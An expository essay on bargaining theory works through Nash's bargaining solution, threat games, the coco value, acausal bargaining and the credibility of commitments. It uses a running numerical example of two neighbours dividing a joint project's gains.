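# Acausal bargaining between agents who can control each other's payoffs outside the negotiation

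## Bargaining and what happens if it fails

Bargaining theory is the branch of game theory that studies parties who can all gain from an agreement but prefer different ones. An employer and a union both lose from a strike, for example, but they prefer different wages. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash modeled such negotiations using only what the parties can get by agreeing and what each of them gets if the talks fail. Textbook models usually treat the second as a given, fixed before the negotiation starts.

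If talks fail, each party may still be able to help or hurt the other, and may decide which to do based on how the other behaved. The parties may also know a good deal about each other before they talk. One may be able to predict the other, or both may reason so similarly that they reach the same decision without communicating. Bargaining that relies on this kind of prediction or similarity, with no messages between the parties, is called acausal bargaining.

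### The bargaining problem and Nash's solution

Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, introduces Nash's method with the example of a country negotiating to join the European Union. The two sides have to settle the tariff that the country will charge on European goods during its accession. If they fail, the old tariff stays in force and the country stays out. An analyst lists the possible agreements, works out what failure would bring, and gives every outcome a number for each side, called its payoff or utility. The rest of the analysis uses only these payoffs. The feasible set is the set of payoff pairs that the possible agreements would produce. The disagreement point is the pair of payoffs the two sides get if they reach no agreement. The surplus is the amount an agreement adds to the two sides' combined no-deal payoffs.

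The theory must give the same answer for any two negotiations with the same feasible set and disagreement point, however much they differ otherwise. Kıbrıs notes that critics have objected to this. The theory treats a party's low no-deal payoff the same way whether the cause is bad luck or the other party's threat to destroy their property.

The standard model also assumes that the feasible set is closed and bounded, so that a best agreement exists. It assumes that the set is convex, meaning that any payoff pair on the straight line between two feasible pairs is feasible too, because the sides can agree to toss a weighted coin between the two agreements. At least one agreement must leave both sides better off than failure. An agreement needs both sides' consent, but either side can bring about the disagreement point alone by refusing, so neither will accept less than its no-deal payoff.

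Write (d₁, d₂) for the disagreement point and (x₁, x₂) for the payoffs from an agreement. The Nash bargaining solution is the feasible agreement, at least as good for each side as no deal, that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point:

(x₁ − d₁) × (x₂ − d₂)

Nash derived the product formula from four properties, or axioms, that he thought an agreement between rational and equally skilled bargainers should have, and proved that only this formula has them all. Pareto optimality rules out an agreement if another would help one side without hurting the other. Symmetry gives the sides equal payoffs when their positions are interchangeable. Scale invariance makes the agreement independent of the units and zero point used to express each side's utility, which are as arbitrary as those on a thermometer. Independence of irrelevant alternatives keeps the agreement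 the same when options the sides would not have chosen are removed from the feasible set.

Demuynck (2026), in *Bargaining Solutions*, gives the full proof, which is short. Scale invariance permits rescaling both utilities so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the product-maximising point is (1, 1). No feasible pair can then add up to more than 2. If one did, convexity would make the whole line from that pair to (1, 1) feasible, and the product would exceed 1 somewhere on that line, which contradicts the choice of (1, 1) as the maximum. So the feasible set fits inside the triangle of non-negative pairs that add up to 2 or less. The triangle is symmetric, so symmetry and Pareto optimality put its solution at (1, 1). Shrinking the triangle to the feasible set removes only options that were not chosen, so the solution stays at (1, 1). Undoing the rescaling shows that the solution to the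 original problem is the point where the product is largest.

How far the result can be relied on depends on its use. Nash meant the formula to describe what bargainers will do, but it can also serve as advice, of the kind an arbitrator gives. Kıbrıs points out that an axiom may suit one application and not another. The symmetry axiom does not fit cases where one side is the better bargainer. Without it, the other three axioms allow a weighted version of the formula, in which each side's gain is raised to an exponent that reflects its bargaining power. The independence axiom has been controversial for decades. The formula depends on the disagreement point whatever the weights, because a utility scale has no natural zero and a side's gain can only be measured against what it would have had otherwise.

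The formula does not always split things equally. In the accession case, suppose the tariff rate is t, between 0 and 1, and the Union's payoff is 1 − t while the country's is t. The product peaks at a tariff of one half. If the country is more averse to risk, with a payoff of √t, the agreed tariff falls to a third. The arithmetic is much simpler under transferable utility, the assumption that payoff can move between the sides one for one, as small sums of money do.

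Nash's own example shows how the bargain changes when the parties can use money. Bill and Jack barter a few household goods, each with a stated value to each of them. With barter alone, the best bargain has Bill giving up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife, which gains Bill 12 and Jack 5. If they can also use money, counted in the same units, Bill no longer needs to give up the ball to even out the trade, and he keeps it because it is worth 2 to him and only 1 to Jack. The total gain rises from 17 to 18, and a payment from Bill to Jack divides it 9 and 9. With transferable utility, the Nash solution always gives each side its no-deal payoff plus half the surplus.

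Two readers of Andrew Critch's essay *«Boundaries», Part 1* (2022) disagreed about how widely the assumption applies. John Wentworth argued that it needs only money or something like it, and stakes small enough that each side values the money roughly in proportion to its amount. It does not, he said, require a judgement about whose welfare counts for more. The assumption is harmless for a quarrel between neighbours, but Daniel Kokotajlo answered that in the cases that matter most the stakes are far too large for money to be valued that way. Wentworth guessed that proportionality at the margin might be enough, but said he had not looked into it.

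### Two neighbours

Ann and Bo live next door to each other. A joint project would bring them 10 in all, which they can divide as they please. If they cannot agree on a division, each takes a fallback, an action outside the negotiation, and each has two to choose from: leave the other alone, or do harm. If both leave the other alone, each has 2. Harm by Ann costs her 1 and costs Bo 4. Harm by Bo costs him 1 and costs Ann 2. Failure to agree can therefore end in any of four ways (Ann's payoff stands first):

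| | Bo leaves Ann alone | Bo harms Ann |
|---|---|---|
| Ann leaves Bo alone | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| Ann harms Bo | 1, −2 | −1, −3 |

Suppose first that harm is ruled out, so the disagreement point stays fixed at (2, 2). The surplus is 10 − 4 = 6. Each neighbour gets 2 plus half the surplus, or 5. The product of their gains is 3 × 3 = 9, whereas a split of 6 and 4 would give 4 × 2 = 8.

In this example, harming the other neighbour always leaves Ann or Bo 1 worse off, whatever the other does. If the talks had failed for good and neither had anything further to gain from the other, neither would do harm. Harm can benefit them only if the prospect of it changes the agreement. Suppose Bo is convinced that Ann will harm him if he refuses her terms, and that he would do nothing in return. The disagreement point is now (1, −2), the surplus is 11, and the Nash solution gives Ann 6.5 and Bo 3.5. Ann has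 gained 1.5 from the prospect of an act that would have left her 1 worse off, and because they agree, she never performs it. Bo has every reason to question whether she would carry out her threat, and to look for one of his own. Nash (1953) took up this situation in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, where he extended his theory to threats.

### When the no-deal payoffs depend on the talks

Nash's 1950 theory avoids these complications by covering only cases in which neither party can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. Under that restriction, the disagreement point is just how well off the two parties are separately. Without it, it is only partly true that either side can bring about disagreement alone. Either Ann or Bo can end the talks alone, but neither can alone choose which of the four cells comes next.

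People who teach negotiation have run into the same difficulty in practice. Roger Fisher, William Ury and Bruce Patton introduced the term BATNA, the best alternative to a negotiated agreement, in *Getting to Yes*. It means one side's best course of action, and its payoff, if there is no deal. Sebenius (2017), in *BATNAs in Negotiation*, considers the idea immensely useful because it makes a negotiator ask of any proposed deal "as compared to what?" But he thinks many people describe it badly. Ury defined a BATNA as the best course of action without the other side's *agreement*, whereas popular guides turned this into the best one can do without the other side at all.

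For many negotiators, that second description makes little practical sense. Sebenius gives the examples of a reasonably contented married couple, the only supplier of a vital component and its only customer, and a dockworkers' union facing the shipping companies of the American West Coast. Each party could in principle walk away, but in practice they will still be dealing with one another after the talks fail, and what either has without a deal depends on what the other does then. Sebenius advises negotiators to ask what would follow from a "no" for both sides, and how to influence it.

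Sebenius says openly that such influence may include making things worse for the other side. In his example, one party to a business dispute is stonewalled, so it hires expensive lawyers and files suit in a favourable court, or persuades the other party that it is about to. This worsens the other party's no-deal prospects and improves the first party's while the two are still negotiating. Sebenius warns that such moves can provoke an irrational escalation. He also warns that a better BATNA does not always bring more power. For example, a husband who tells his wife that he has lined up an excellent replacement may not make her more accommodating.

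In the neighbours example, Bo's BATNA is to leave Ann alone, because that is his best action without a deal whatever she does. But the payoff from that action depends on Ann. Bo gets 2 if she leaves him alone and −2 if she does not, so he cannot work out the least he should accept in a deal until he has formed a view of what she will do without one.

Critch adds that the fallback may itself depend on what happened in the talks. In his example, one party to a business negotiation makes an unacceptable threat. If the talks had failed in the ordinary way, the other negotiator would have gone home and forgotten about it. Because of the threat, the negotiator goes to the police and has the threatener arrested. The threatener's payoff outside the negotiation therefore depends on their conduct inside it and could not have been set as a constant beforehand. Critch concludes that a fixed fallback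 payoff makes sense only where something protects each party's fallback. He suggests that existing boundaries between the parties could supply the disagreement point. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov imagined a hierarchy of bargains over the fallbacks.

Ann would lower Bo's no-deal payoff to get better terms from him, whereas Critch's negotiator, by calling the police, lowers the threatener's payoff in response to such an attempt. Bo could adopt a similar rule: if the talks fail, leave Ann alone unless she has threatened harm, in which case harm her. A rule like this, which specifies an agent's action for everything it might observe, is called a policy. If Ann threatens Bo and carries out the threat, his policy changes their payoffs from (1, −2) to (−1, −3), so Ann loses 2 and Bo loses 1.

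Bo would lose that 1 by carrying out his policy, so when the moment comes he would do better to let the matter drop, and Ann may expect him to. His policy protects him only if he has a commitment, meaning a binding choice of how he will respond to her, and she knows about it. Critch's negotiator has less difficulty because the police do most of the enforcement and are not much concerned about the expense.

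Allowing policies and commitments also enlarges the range of possible outcomes. Critch cites the folk theorems, which cover games where players can make commitments or meet repeatedly. They show that a very large set of outcomes can be equilibria, meaning that no player gains by changing course alone. A 5–5 split can be stable if each neighbour has the right policy, but so can quite lopsided splits. Bargaining theory is meant to select one of these outcomes, but Nash's method requires a disagreement point, which is no longer settled once the neighbours can adopt policies.

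### Influence without contact

So far Ann and Bo have learned about each other by talking, but they could also bargain without talking. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) included tacit bargaining, in which adversaries watch each other and each acts knowing that the other is anticipating him, for example when taking the right of way from a taxi. Two drivers at a junction can still see each other, whereas acausal influence involves no signal between the agents. One agent's choice depends on the other's through prediction, shared reasoning or correlation.

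The usual illustration is a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of oneself. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a version in which an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000. If both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the other receives nothing. Neither can affect the other's choice, and both know they reason the same way.

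Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects, which here is defecting. The agent reasons that she can't affect her twin's choice, and that defecting adds $1,000 to her winnings whatever the twin does. The twin reasons the same way, and both leave with $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares propose that she instead ask what would follow if the reasoning she shares with her twin led to cooperating, and what would follow if it led to defecting. If it leads her to cooperate, it leads her twin to cooperate too. On that view she cooperates and gets the million.

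Carlsmith (2021), in *Can you control the past?*, makes the case more vivid with two identical, deterministic computer programs in identical simulated rooms, too far apart for any signal to arrive in time. Whatever one writes on its whiteboard appears on the other's. One cannot cooperate while the other defects, so Carlsmith sees no sense in weighing those outcomes. Some readers objected that he says each copy "controls" the other but describes only a correlation. They have a point about the word, but the correlation still bears on the agent's practical question of what to expect if she cooperates.

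Philosophers have not settled whether acausal influence should affect a bargainer's choices. David Lewis showed in 1979 that the twin case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take a closed box alone or take both it and $1,000 in plain view. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if she foresaw that the agent would take it alone. In the 2009 survey of philosophers that Carlsmith cites, 31% would take both boxes, 21% would take only the closed one, and nearly half gave some other answer.

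The influence can arise through prediction, as in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and an accurate model of her to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which give the same answer to the same sum without any connection between them. If Bo can model Ann well enough, he does not need to hear her threat. He can work out what she would do if he refused her terms and make his offer accordingly. If Ann knows this, she has a reason to become someone who would choose a fallback that benefits her when Bo predicts it. The same applies, with less guesswork, if Bo can read Ann's decision procedure directly, as one program can read another's code.

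Correlation can have a similar effect even when nobody predicts anybody, and it need not be perfect. Carlsmith argues that much of it would survive a copying error, or a blue hat in one room and a red one in the other. In the dilemma above, let q be the probability that the twin's choice matches the agent's own. Cooperating then brings $1,000,000 × q on average and defecting brings $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × q, so cooperating is better when q is above 0.5005. This calculation uses evidential decision theory, which recommends the act one would be happiest to learn one had chosen. Yudkowsky and Soares count the correlation if both choices come from the same reasoning. They ignore it if it is merely statistical, like the link between smoking and cancer in an imaginary world where a single lesion causes both cancer and the taste for tobacco. In the neighbours' case, perfectly correlated fallbacks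 would leave only the outcomes (2, 2) and (−1, −3). Ann could no longer get the outcome that made her threat attractive, in which she does harm and Bo does not.

An agent may also choose a policy before knowing which position it will occupy, or act as though it had. Carlsmith suspects that a workable decision theory has to include something like this, where an agent follows the policy it would have wanted to commit to from a standpoint that leaves out some of what it now knows. For example, an agent may be equally likely to turn out to be Ann or Bo. Every division of the 10 is worth 5 to her on average, so she has little reason to care about the split. She mainly wants to avoid a breakdown, a failure to agree after which the fallbacks are carried out, since mutual harm is worth −2 on average and being left alone is worth 2. An Ann who already knows that she is Ann may see no reason to ignore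 the fact that her harm lowers Bo's payoff by 4 while his lowers hers by only 2. Carlsmith admits that it is extremely unclear which standpoint is right.

Ann and Bo therefore must consider more than the sum of 10 and the starting point of (2, 2). Each can hurt the other if the talks fail, and can make that harm depend on what the other does during the talks. Each may also know or share the other's way of deciding before they communicate. Which agreement will they reach, given what each can do and foresee?

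## Working out the agreement when both sides can threaten harm

Ann and Bo have no disagreement point until each has decided what to do if the talks fail. In his 1953 paper, Nash made that decision the first move of the game. He assumed that each side knows the other's options and payoffs, that each can commit to a fallback, and that someone will enforce any agreement they reach.

### Nash's threat game

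Ann and Bo each choose a fallback, without seeing the other's choice, and bind themselves to it. They then reveal their choices. Next, again without seeing the other's choice, each names a demand, meaning the payoff they insist on getting from a deal. If some feasible agreement meets both demands, each side gets what it demanded. If none does, both carry out their fallbacks, even if they would now prefer not to.

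We solve such a game by working backwards from the end. Suppose both neighbours chose harm, so without a deal Ann gets −1 and Bo gets −3. The project brings in 10, so the surplus is 14. If Ann demands a gain of 10 over her no-deal payoff, Bo's best reply is to demand a gain of 4, since asking for more would wreck the deal and asking for less would gain him less. Ann's best reply to his 4 is 10. These demands are therefore an equilibrium, as is any other pair that exactly uses up the surplus, such as 7 and 7 or 1 and 13.

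Nash narrowed the possibilities by adding a little uncertainty. Suppose neither neighbour is quite sure how much there is to divide, so the chance of agreement falls smoothly as their demands rise. Say Ann asks for a gain of 10 and Bo for 4, and the chance of agreement is 95%, but would fall to 94% if either asked for another 0.1. Asking for that much more would lower Ann's expected gain from 9.5 to about 9.49 (10.1 × 0.94), but raise Bo's from 3.8 to about 3.85. Only Bo should ask for more, because he has less to lose than Ann if the deal falls through.

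Let a and b be the gains that Ann and Bo demand, and let p be the probability that their demands are compatible, which depends on a + b. Ann chooses a to maximise a × p. At her best choice, the expected benefit of demanding slightly more, which is p per unit, equals the expected loss, which is a times the rate at which p falls. Similarly, for Bo, p equals b times the same rate, so a and b must be equal. As the uncertainty shrinks towards zero, a + b approaches 14, and each neighbour's gain approaches 7.

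Without transferable utility, the same reasoning leads to the Nash bargaining solution. Nash also derived his answer from a set of axioms. The equal division of the surplus needs either those axioms or the uncertainty argument, because the original game, where everyone knows the exact total, does not rule out a division of 13 and 1.

### Choosing what to threaten

Both neighbours can now work out what any pair of fallbacks would lead to. Write s for the largest total they can reach together, and d₁ and d₂ for the no-deal payoffs of Ann and Bo. With transferable utility, Ann gets her no-deal payoff plus half the surplus:

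d₁ + ½(s − d₁ − d₂) = ½s + ½(d₁ − d₂)

Bo gets ½s − ½(d₁ − d₂). The total s is the same whatever they threaten, so the fallbacks affect the agreement only through the difference d₁ − d₂, as Kohlberg and Neyman (2021) explain in *Cooperative strategic games*. A fallback that would lower each neighbour's payoff by 3 therefore leaves the agreement unchanged, while one that would lower Ann's by 1 and Bo's by 4 gives Ann a larger share.

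Ann therefore wants the difference to be as large as possible and Bo wants it as small as possible. They have a common interest in reaching a deal, but in choosing fallbacks their interests are completely opposed, which makes this part of the game zero-sum. John von Neumann's minimax theorem says that every such game between two players has a value, δ. Ann has a way of choosing her fallback that keeps the difference at δ or above on average, whatever Bo does, and Bo has one that keeps it at δ or below. (Either may have to choose at random, with suitable odds.) The agreement is then:

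Ann: ½s + ½δ  Bo: ½s − ½δ

So the choice of fallbacks, unlike the choice of demands, has a definite answer from the start. Much of this still holds without transferable utility. Every agreement Ann and Bo might reach is Pareto optimal, so any change of fallback that improves Ann's terms must worsen Bo's, and they still have opposed interests in choosing fallbacks.

For the neighbours, subtracting Bo's no-deal payoff from Ann's gives this game:

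| Ann's payoff minus Bo's | Bo leaves Ann alone | Bo harms Ann |
|---|---|---|
| Ann leaves Bo alone | 0 | −1 |
| Ann harms Bo | 3 | 2 |

Ann's harm raises the difference by 3 whatever Bo does, so she commits to it. Bo's harm lowers the difference by 1 whatever Ann does, so he also commits. The value δ is therefore 2, which gives Ann 5 + 1 = 6 and Bo 5 − 1 = 4. Adding 7 to each of their no-deal payoffs, −1 and −3, gives the same answer. If Bo did not threaten in return, the difference would be 3, which gives the earlier split of 6.5 and 3.5.

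In this example, a threat is worth half the damage it would do, minus half of what the person making it would lose by carrying it out. Ann's is worth (4 − 1) ÷ 2 = 1.5, and Bo's is worth (2 − 1) ÷ 2 = 0.5. If Ann lost 3 by harming Bo instead of 1, her threat would be worth 0.5 and the split would be 5 and 5. If she lost more than 4, she would do better not to make the threat.

An older method, Lloyd Shapley's original value for games, doesn't account for what players lose by carrying out their threats. It starts from what each player can guarantee alone against an opponent intent on harming them. Ann can guarantee herself 0 and Bo can guarantee himself −2, whether Ann loses 1 or 3 by harming Bo, so Shapley's method gives 6 and 4 in both cases. Kohlberg and Neyman note that Shapley himself recognized the problem that his starting figures don't distinguish a threat that hurts only its target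 from one that hurts both sides. They prefer the version that John Harsanyi built on Nash's threat game, in which players gain less from threats that hurt them more to carry out.

### The coco value

The economist Ehud Kalai and the computer scientist Adam Kalai reached the same calculation by a different route. In Kalai and Kalai (2013), *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, they split any two-player game into a part where the players want the same thing and a part where they want opposite things. If A and B are the two players' payoffs in a given cell of the table, then

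(A, B) = (½(A + B), ½(A + B)) + (½(A − B), ½(B − A))

The first pair on the right gives both players the average of their payoffs, which makes a team game. The second pair adds up to zero, which makes a zero-sum game. Both have obvious solutions, since a team picks its best cell and opponents play for the minimax value. The cooperative–competitive value, or coco value, is the sum of the payoffs from these two solutions.

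The neighbours' table cannot be used directly in this formula because it covers only what happens without a deal, and its best total is 4. Adding a third action, signing the agreement, fixes this. If both sign, the project goes ahead and each receives 5 before any further payment. If only one signs, the signature has no effect and the signer counts as having left the other alone. The best average in the enlarged table is 5. In the zero-sum part, both neighbours still choose harm, and the value of that part to Ann is half of 2, or 1. The coco value is (5, 5) + (1, −1) = (6, 4), as before. Both neighbours sign, and Bo pays Ann 1.

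If the whole 10 first arrived in Ann's account, she would have to pay Bo 4. The final division would be the same, because the fallbacks that determine it would not change.

Kalai and Kalai point out that with transferable utility, the main solutions for bargaining with chosen threats all coincide, including those of Nash, Harsanyi, Howard Raiffa and Reinhard Selten. That is good evidence that the arithmetic is right once both sides can bind themselves and pay each other, but much weaker evidence that real bargainers can do so, because all these solutions assume it.

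Kalai and Kalai also give axioms from which the coco value follows. When both players know all the payoffs, five are enough:

- The players reach the largest total available.
- Adding a constant to one player's payoffs in every cell adds the same constant to that player's value.
- Removing one of a player's actions never raises that player's value.
- A player who gets more than the other in every cell has a value at least as large as the other's.
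- Adding or removing an action that merely duplicates a random mixture of others changes nothing.

For players with private information, a sixth axiom says that a player never gains by knowing less.

The proof shows where the threats come in. Adding constants to the payoffs can turn any game into one whose coco value is (0, 0), so we only need to prove that the axioms give (0, 0) in that case. We first give Bo an extra action that pays both players 0 whatever Ann does. Bo's value cannot fall, and the best total is still 0, so Ann's value cannot rise. We then remove all of Ann's actions except the mixture that is best for her in the zero-sum part, which also cannot raise her value. With that mixture she gets at least as much as Bo in every cell, so her value is at least as large as his. The two values add up to 0, so hers is 0 or more. Neither change could raise it, so it was also 0 or more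 in the original game. The same argument shows that Bo's value is 0 or more, so both values are 0.

The axiom about removing actions is what makes threats worth something, because it treats the ability to do harm as an asset. Kalai and Kalai defend it with an example of two people who share a lawn. If only one of them waters it, the one who waters gains 1 and the other gains 5. If neither does, or both do, they get nothing. The coco value is 3 each, with a payment of 2 to whoever does the watering. If a person whose sprinkler broke could collect 5 while the other watered for 1, both would have a reason to break their own sprinkler first. Under the coco value, the split stays at 3 each after a sprinkler breaks, so neither gains by breaking their own.

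They concede that the answer looks different if only one person owns the lawn and the other just likes looking at it. It may then be unfair for the owner to demand money for watering her own grass, even though the payoffs are identical. The pseudonymous writer Diffractor has similarly objected that the coco value rewards players for inventing nastier threats.

The formula also does not work as it stands for three players. Their payoff table still divides into a common part and a competitive part, but the competitive part has no minimax value, because that concept is defined only for two sides. Kohlberg and Neyman address this by imagining a contest between every possible group and everyone outside it, with each side acting as a single player. For each player, they average the values of these contests over all groups of a given size that include that player, then average the results over the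 sizes. For Ann, this means averaging 2, the value of her contest with Bo, and 10, the total the two can reach together, which gives 6 again.

Their extension needs different axioms, because they consider the axiom about getting more in every cell unreasonable for larger groups. It also becomes cumbersome, since each player in a ten-player game belongs to 512 groups. The method assumes that everyone outside a group would unite against it.

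### When the sides value money differently

The formula relies on transferable utility both to divide the surplus and to subtract Bo's payoff from Ann's. So Kokotajlo's objection about very large stakes applies to the choice of threats as well as to the division.

Suppose the numbers in the neighbours' example are sums of money. Ann still values money in proportion to its amount, but Bo's payoff from a sum m is √(m + 4), so each further loss hurts him more than the one before. Maximising the product of their gains for each pair of fallbacks gives Bo these amounts out of the 10:

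| What Bo gets in the agreement | Bo threatens nothing | Bo threatens harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ann threatens nothing | 4.9 | 5.2 |
| Ann threatens harm | 2.8 | 2.7 |

Ann should still threaten harm, but Bo now does slightly better by threatening nothing in return. If the talks failed, retaliation would lower his payoff from −2 to −3 and Ann's by 2. Bo is already so badly off at −2 that losing 1 more would weaken his bargaining position more than losing 2 would weaken Ann's. He ends up with 2.8 in the agreement instead of 4.

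Wentworth guessed that proportionality at the margin might be enough, and the example suggests he was partly right. Near the agreement, Bo exchanges money for payoff at a nearly constant rate, which the analyst can use to convert his payoffs into Ann's units. But the fallbacks are far from the agreement. At that rate, going from −2 to −3 is a loss of about 2.2 for Bo, more than Ann's loss of 2, and no one could discover this from the marginal rate alone. The analyst has to know how Bo values every outcome, including the disastrous ones.

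Without transferable utility, the theorists' solutions also differ. Kalai and Kalai explain that Nash and Raiffa used different rules for dividing the gains, each with its own axioms. The rules give the same answer only when players can transfer payoff one for one, so extending the coco value to games without such transfers means choosing between the rules.

In *A coco theory for cooperative bargaining*, Rachmilevitch (2025) defines a decomposition for bargaining solutions similar to the coco decomposition and takes it as an axiom. He proves that the Nash bargaining solution is the only scale-invariant solution that satisfies the axiom. Anyone who finds the coco decomposition natural therefore has a reason to use Nash's product when the agents cannot use money to transfer utility. The theorem concerns how to divide the gains and does not show that threats should count.

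### Whether anyone would carry out the threats

The split of 6 and 4 depends on Ann and Bo binding themselves to their fallbacks. If they cannot, neither would do harm after the talks failed, since that would lower their own payoff by 1 and gain them nothing. Both can foresee this during the talks, so neither has any reason to give in to a threat. The disagreement point then returns to (2, 2) and the split to 5 and 5.

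| Who can commit to harm | No-deal payoffs (Ann, Bo) | Agreement (Ann, Bo) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2, 2 | 5, 5 |
| Ann only | 1, −2 | 6.5, 3.5 |
| Bo only | 0, 1 | 4.5, 5.5 |
| Both | −1, −3 | 6, 4 |

Bo would prefer that nobody could commit to harm, but if Ann can, he is better off if he can too. In an intermediate case, where Bo makes no threat and thinks there is a 50% chance that Ann would carry out hers, she gets 5.75.

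Some threats need no commitment. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) describes two hot-dog sellers who can each set up at a beach with 200 customers or an airport with 80. If they choose the same place, they share the customers. One makes $3 per customer and the other $1. Without a deal, each does best at the beach whatever the other does, and they earn $300 and $100. If the less profitable seller moves to the airport, the total rises from $400 to $680, which they divide $440 and $240. Each can believe the other's threat because the threat point is what they would do anyway if the talks failed, whereas neither Ann nor Bo would choose theirs at the time.

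Some theorists count a threat even if the player making it would not want to carry it out. Kohlberg and Neyman discuss a game where one player can reduce both players' payoffs to zero at some cost to herself. Without bargaining, she never does it, and they get 1 and 5. Kohlberg and Neyman argue that a cooperative process cannot ignore her power to do it, and they value the game at 3 for each player. This is defensible as a rule for an arbitrator, who has to decide what each player's position is worth, but it is hard to believe as a forecast of what two people will agree to when both know that she would back down. Harsanyi and Selten, in a passage that Kalai and Kalai quote, made the ability to commit part of their definition of a bargaining situation with variable threats.

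An arbitrator can also supply the commitment. In one procedure that Kalai and Kalai propose, each player says whether they will take part and names a fallback. If either refuses, both must carry out their fallbacks. If both agree, they cooperate, and the fallbacks are used only to calculate who pays whom. Bo would then take part and receive 4, since refusing would leave him with −2 at best. But if he did refuse, somebody would have to make Ann harm him when she no longer wanted to. Kalai and Kalai acknowledge that countries may have no arbitrator who can hold them to their commitments.

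### How to make a threat believable

Schelling asked how people manage this without an arbitrator. He started from the paradox that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." In his example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. He makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third person that he will pay no more than $16,000. Paying even $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, so he can show the seller, without bluffing, that a higher price is not worth paying.

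Ann could similarly deposit 2 with an acquaintance, who keeps the money if Bo refuses her terms and she doesn't harm Bo. After a refusal, she would lose 1 by harming Bo and 2 by sparing him, so she would carry out the threat. But Schelling noticed that such contracts are vulnerable because the other side can approach the third person. If the acquaintance expects Ann to carry out the threat, he expects to keep nothing, so Bo can pay him a small sum to release her from the contract. The contract works only if the third person is hard to reach or has his own reasons not to renegotiate.

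Reputation is often a better way to make a threat credible. Schelling observes that an insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private motorist can, because it has many later accidents to settle and looking soft now would hurt it in those. Ann could rely on her reputation if she had a dozen other neighbours to bargain with and all of them would hear what she threatened and whether she did it. If the quarrel is private, or will never come up again, her reputation is not at stake and cannot make the threat credible. She could also use an agent who is paid a fee to carry out the threat and loses nothing by doing so.

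Any commitment device must still bind Ann after her threat has failed. Calling off the harm would then leave Ann better off by 1 and Bo by 4, so both would welcome an excuse to do so. Schelling concludes that a threat should leave as little as possible to judgement. If Ann has threatened harm unless Bo is "reasonable", he can expect her to decide that he was reasonable so that she doesn't have to carry out the threat. The person under threat also has defences, such as becoming impossible to contact or visibly committing to a course of action, but they work only if used before the other side has bound itself.

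Schelling thought it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to make such commitments. A 5 and 5 split is therefore the better forecast for two ordinary neighbours discussing one project. The 6 and 4 split applies when both sides have a reliable way to bind themselves and each can see that the other has done so.

Even then, the outcome depends heavily on what the players can commit to. In Nash's game they commit to fallbacks but not to demands. Schelling imagined a society where anyone can make a final offer by saying "cross my heart", and the first person to say it wins. If Ann could commit before Bo to both her terms and her fallback, he would have to choose between her offer and −2. She could take the entire 10 and make him pay her almost 2 more. So Nash's result requires that both players can commit at the same time, and only to their fallbacks. Kalai and Kalai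 make a similar point about the shared lawn when only one sprinkler works. Its owner could leave her gardener irrevocable orders to water only if the other player pays 4, while the other player could walk away and expect her to water for nothing. They present the coco value as a way for an arbitrator to balance such contradictory commitments, which is a weaker claim than saying the players would reach it themselves.

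A threat that Ann can carry out in parts needs less commitment than one she must carry out all at once. Schelling recommends dividing a large threat into a series of small ones, so that the first few can show that the rest will follow. If Ann could do the harm in quarters, the first quarter would lower her payoff by only 0.25 and Bo's by 1. That might be worth doing to show Bo she will continue, even though carrying out the whole threat is not. The economists Dilip Abreu and David Pearce have analysed this kind of situation, in which someone carries out part of a threat while talks continue.

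## Working out the agreement when payoffs continue during the talks

During a strike, the workers lose wages and the firm loses output every week until they sign a contract. Each side harms the other while they negotiate, and each can watch what the other does before making its next offer. This resembles Schelling's advice to divide a large threat into small ones, and it changes which threats are believable.

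In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995), two players bargain over a sum that arrives in every period and take turns proposing how to divide it. If the other player accepts, the division binds both from then on. If the other player refuses, they play the no-deal game once and collect its payoffs, and then the player who refused makes the next offer.

For Ann and Bo, let the project bring in 10 every year once they agree, and let the table of no-deal payoffs describe each year until then. Suppose each counts a payoff next year as worth 90% of the same payoff now. Ann makes the first offer, and for the moment neither does harm. Write x for Ann's yearly share when she makes the offer and y for her share when Bo makes it. Ann offers Bo just enough that he does not prefer to refuse, take his 2 for a year and then make an offer of his own. Bo treats her the same way:

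10 − x = 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (10 − y)
y = 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × x

The solution gives Ann about 5.16 when she offers and 4.84 when Bo does. The advantage of making the offer shrinks as the neighbours become more patient, and both figures approach 5. If they were bound to no-deal payoffs of d₁ and d₂ every year, Ann's share would approach ½(10 + d₁ − d₂), which is Nash's formula again.

Each equation contains only the no-deal payoff of the person replying. The person offering expects the offer to succeed, so what they would get after a refusal does not matter. Ann therefore wants a high payoff for herself in the years when she refuses and a low payoff for Bo in the years when he refuses. These are different years, so the neighbours can behave differently in each.

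### Many agreements, and costly delay

Suppose Ann and Bo both expect to leave each other alone after Bo refuses an offer. They also expect that after Ann refuses one, Bo will harm her for a year and she will not retaliate. Refusing then gives Bo 2 and Ann 0, a pair of payoffs that appears in no single cell of the table. The same equations now give Ann about 4.21 when she makes the offer and 3.79 when Bo does, and both amounts approach 4 as the neighbours become more patient.

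Bo needs no commitment to carry this out. If he spares Ann when he is supposed to harm her, both expect to return to the harmless terms. He would save 1 for one year but lose nearly 1 in every year after the agreement. If the talks had failed for good, he would have no later gains to lose by sparing her.

Ann could instead harm Bo whenever he refuses, while Bo spares her whenever she refuses. The no-deal payoffs that matter are then 2 for Ann and −2 for Bo, and Ann's share approaches 7. By Busch and Wen's method, 4 and 7 are the extremes for Ann's share, and if the neighbours are patient enough, any share between them can be an equilibrium. Both the peaceful 5 and Nash's 6 lie in that range, and the model gives no reason to prefer either.

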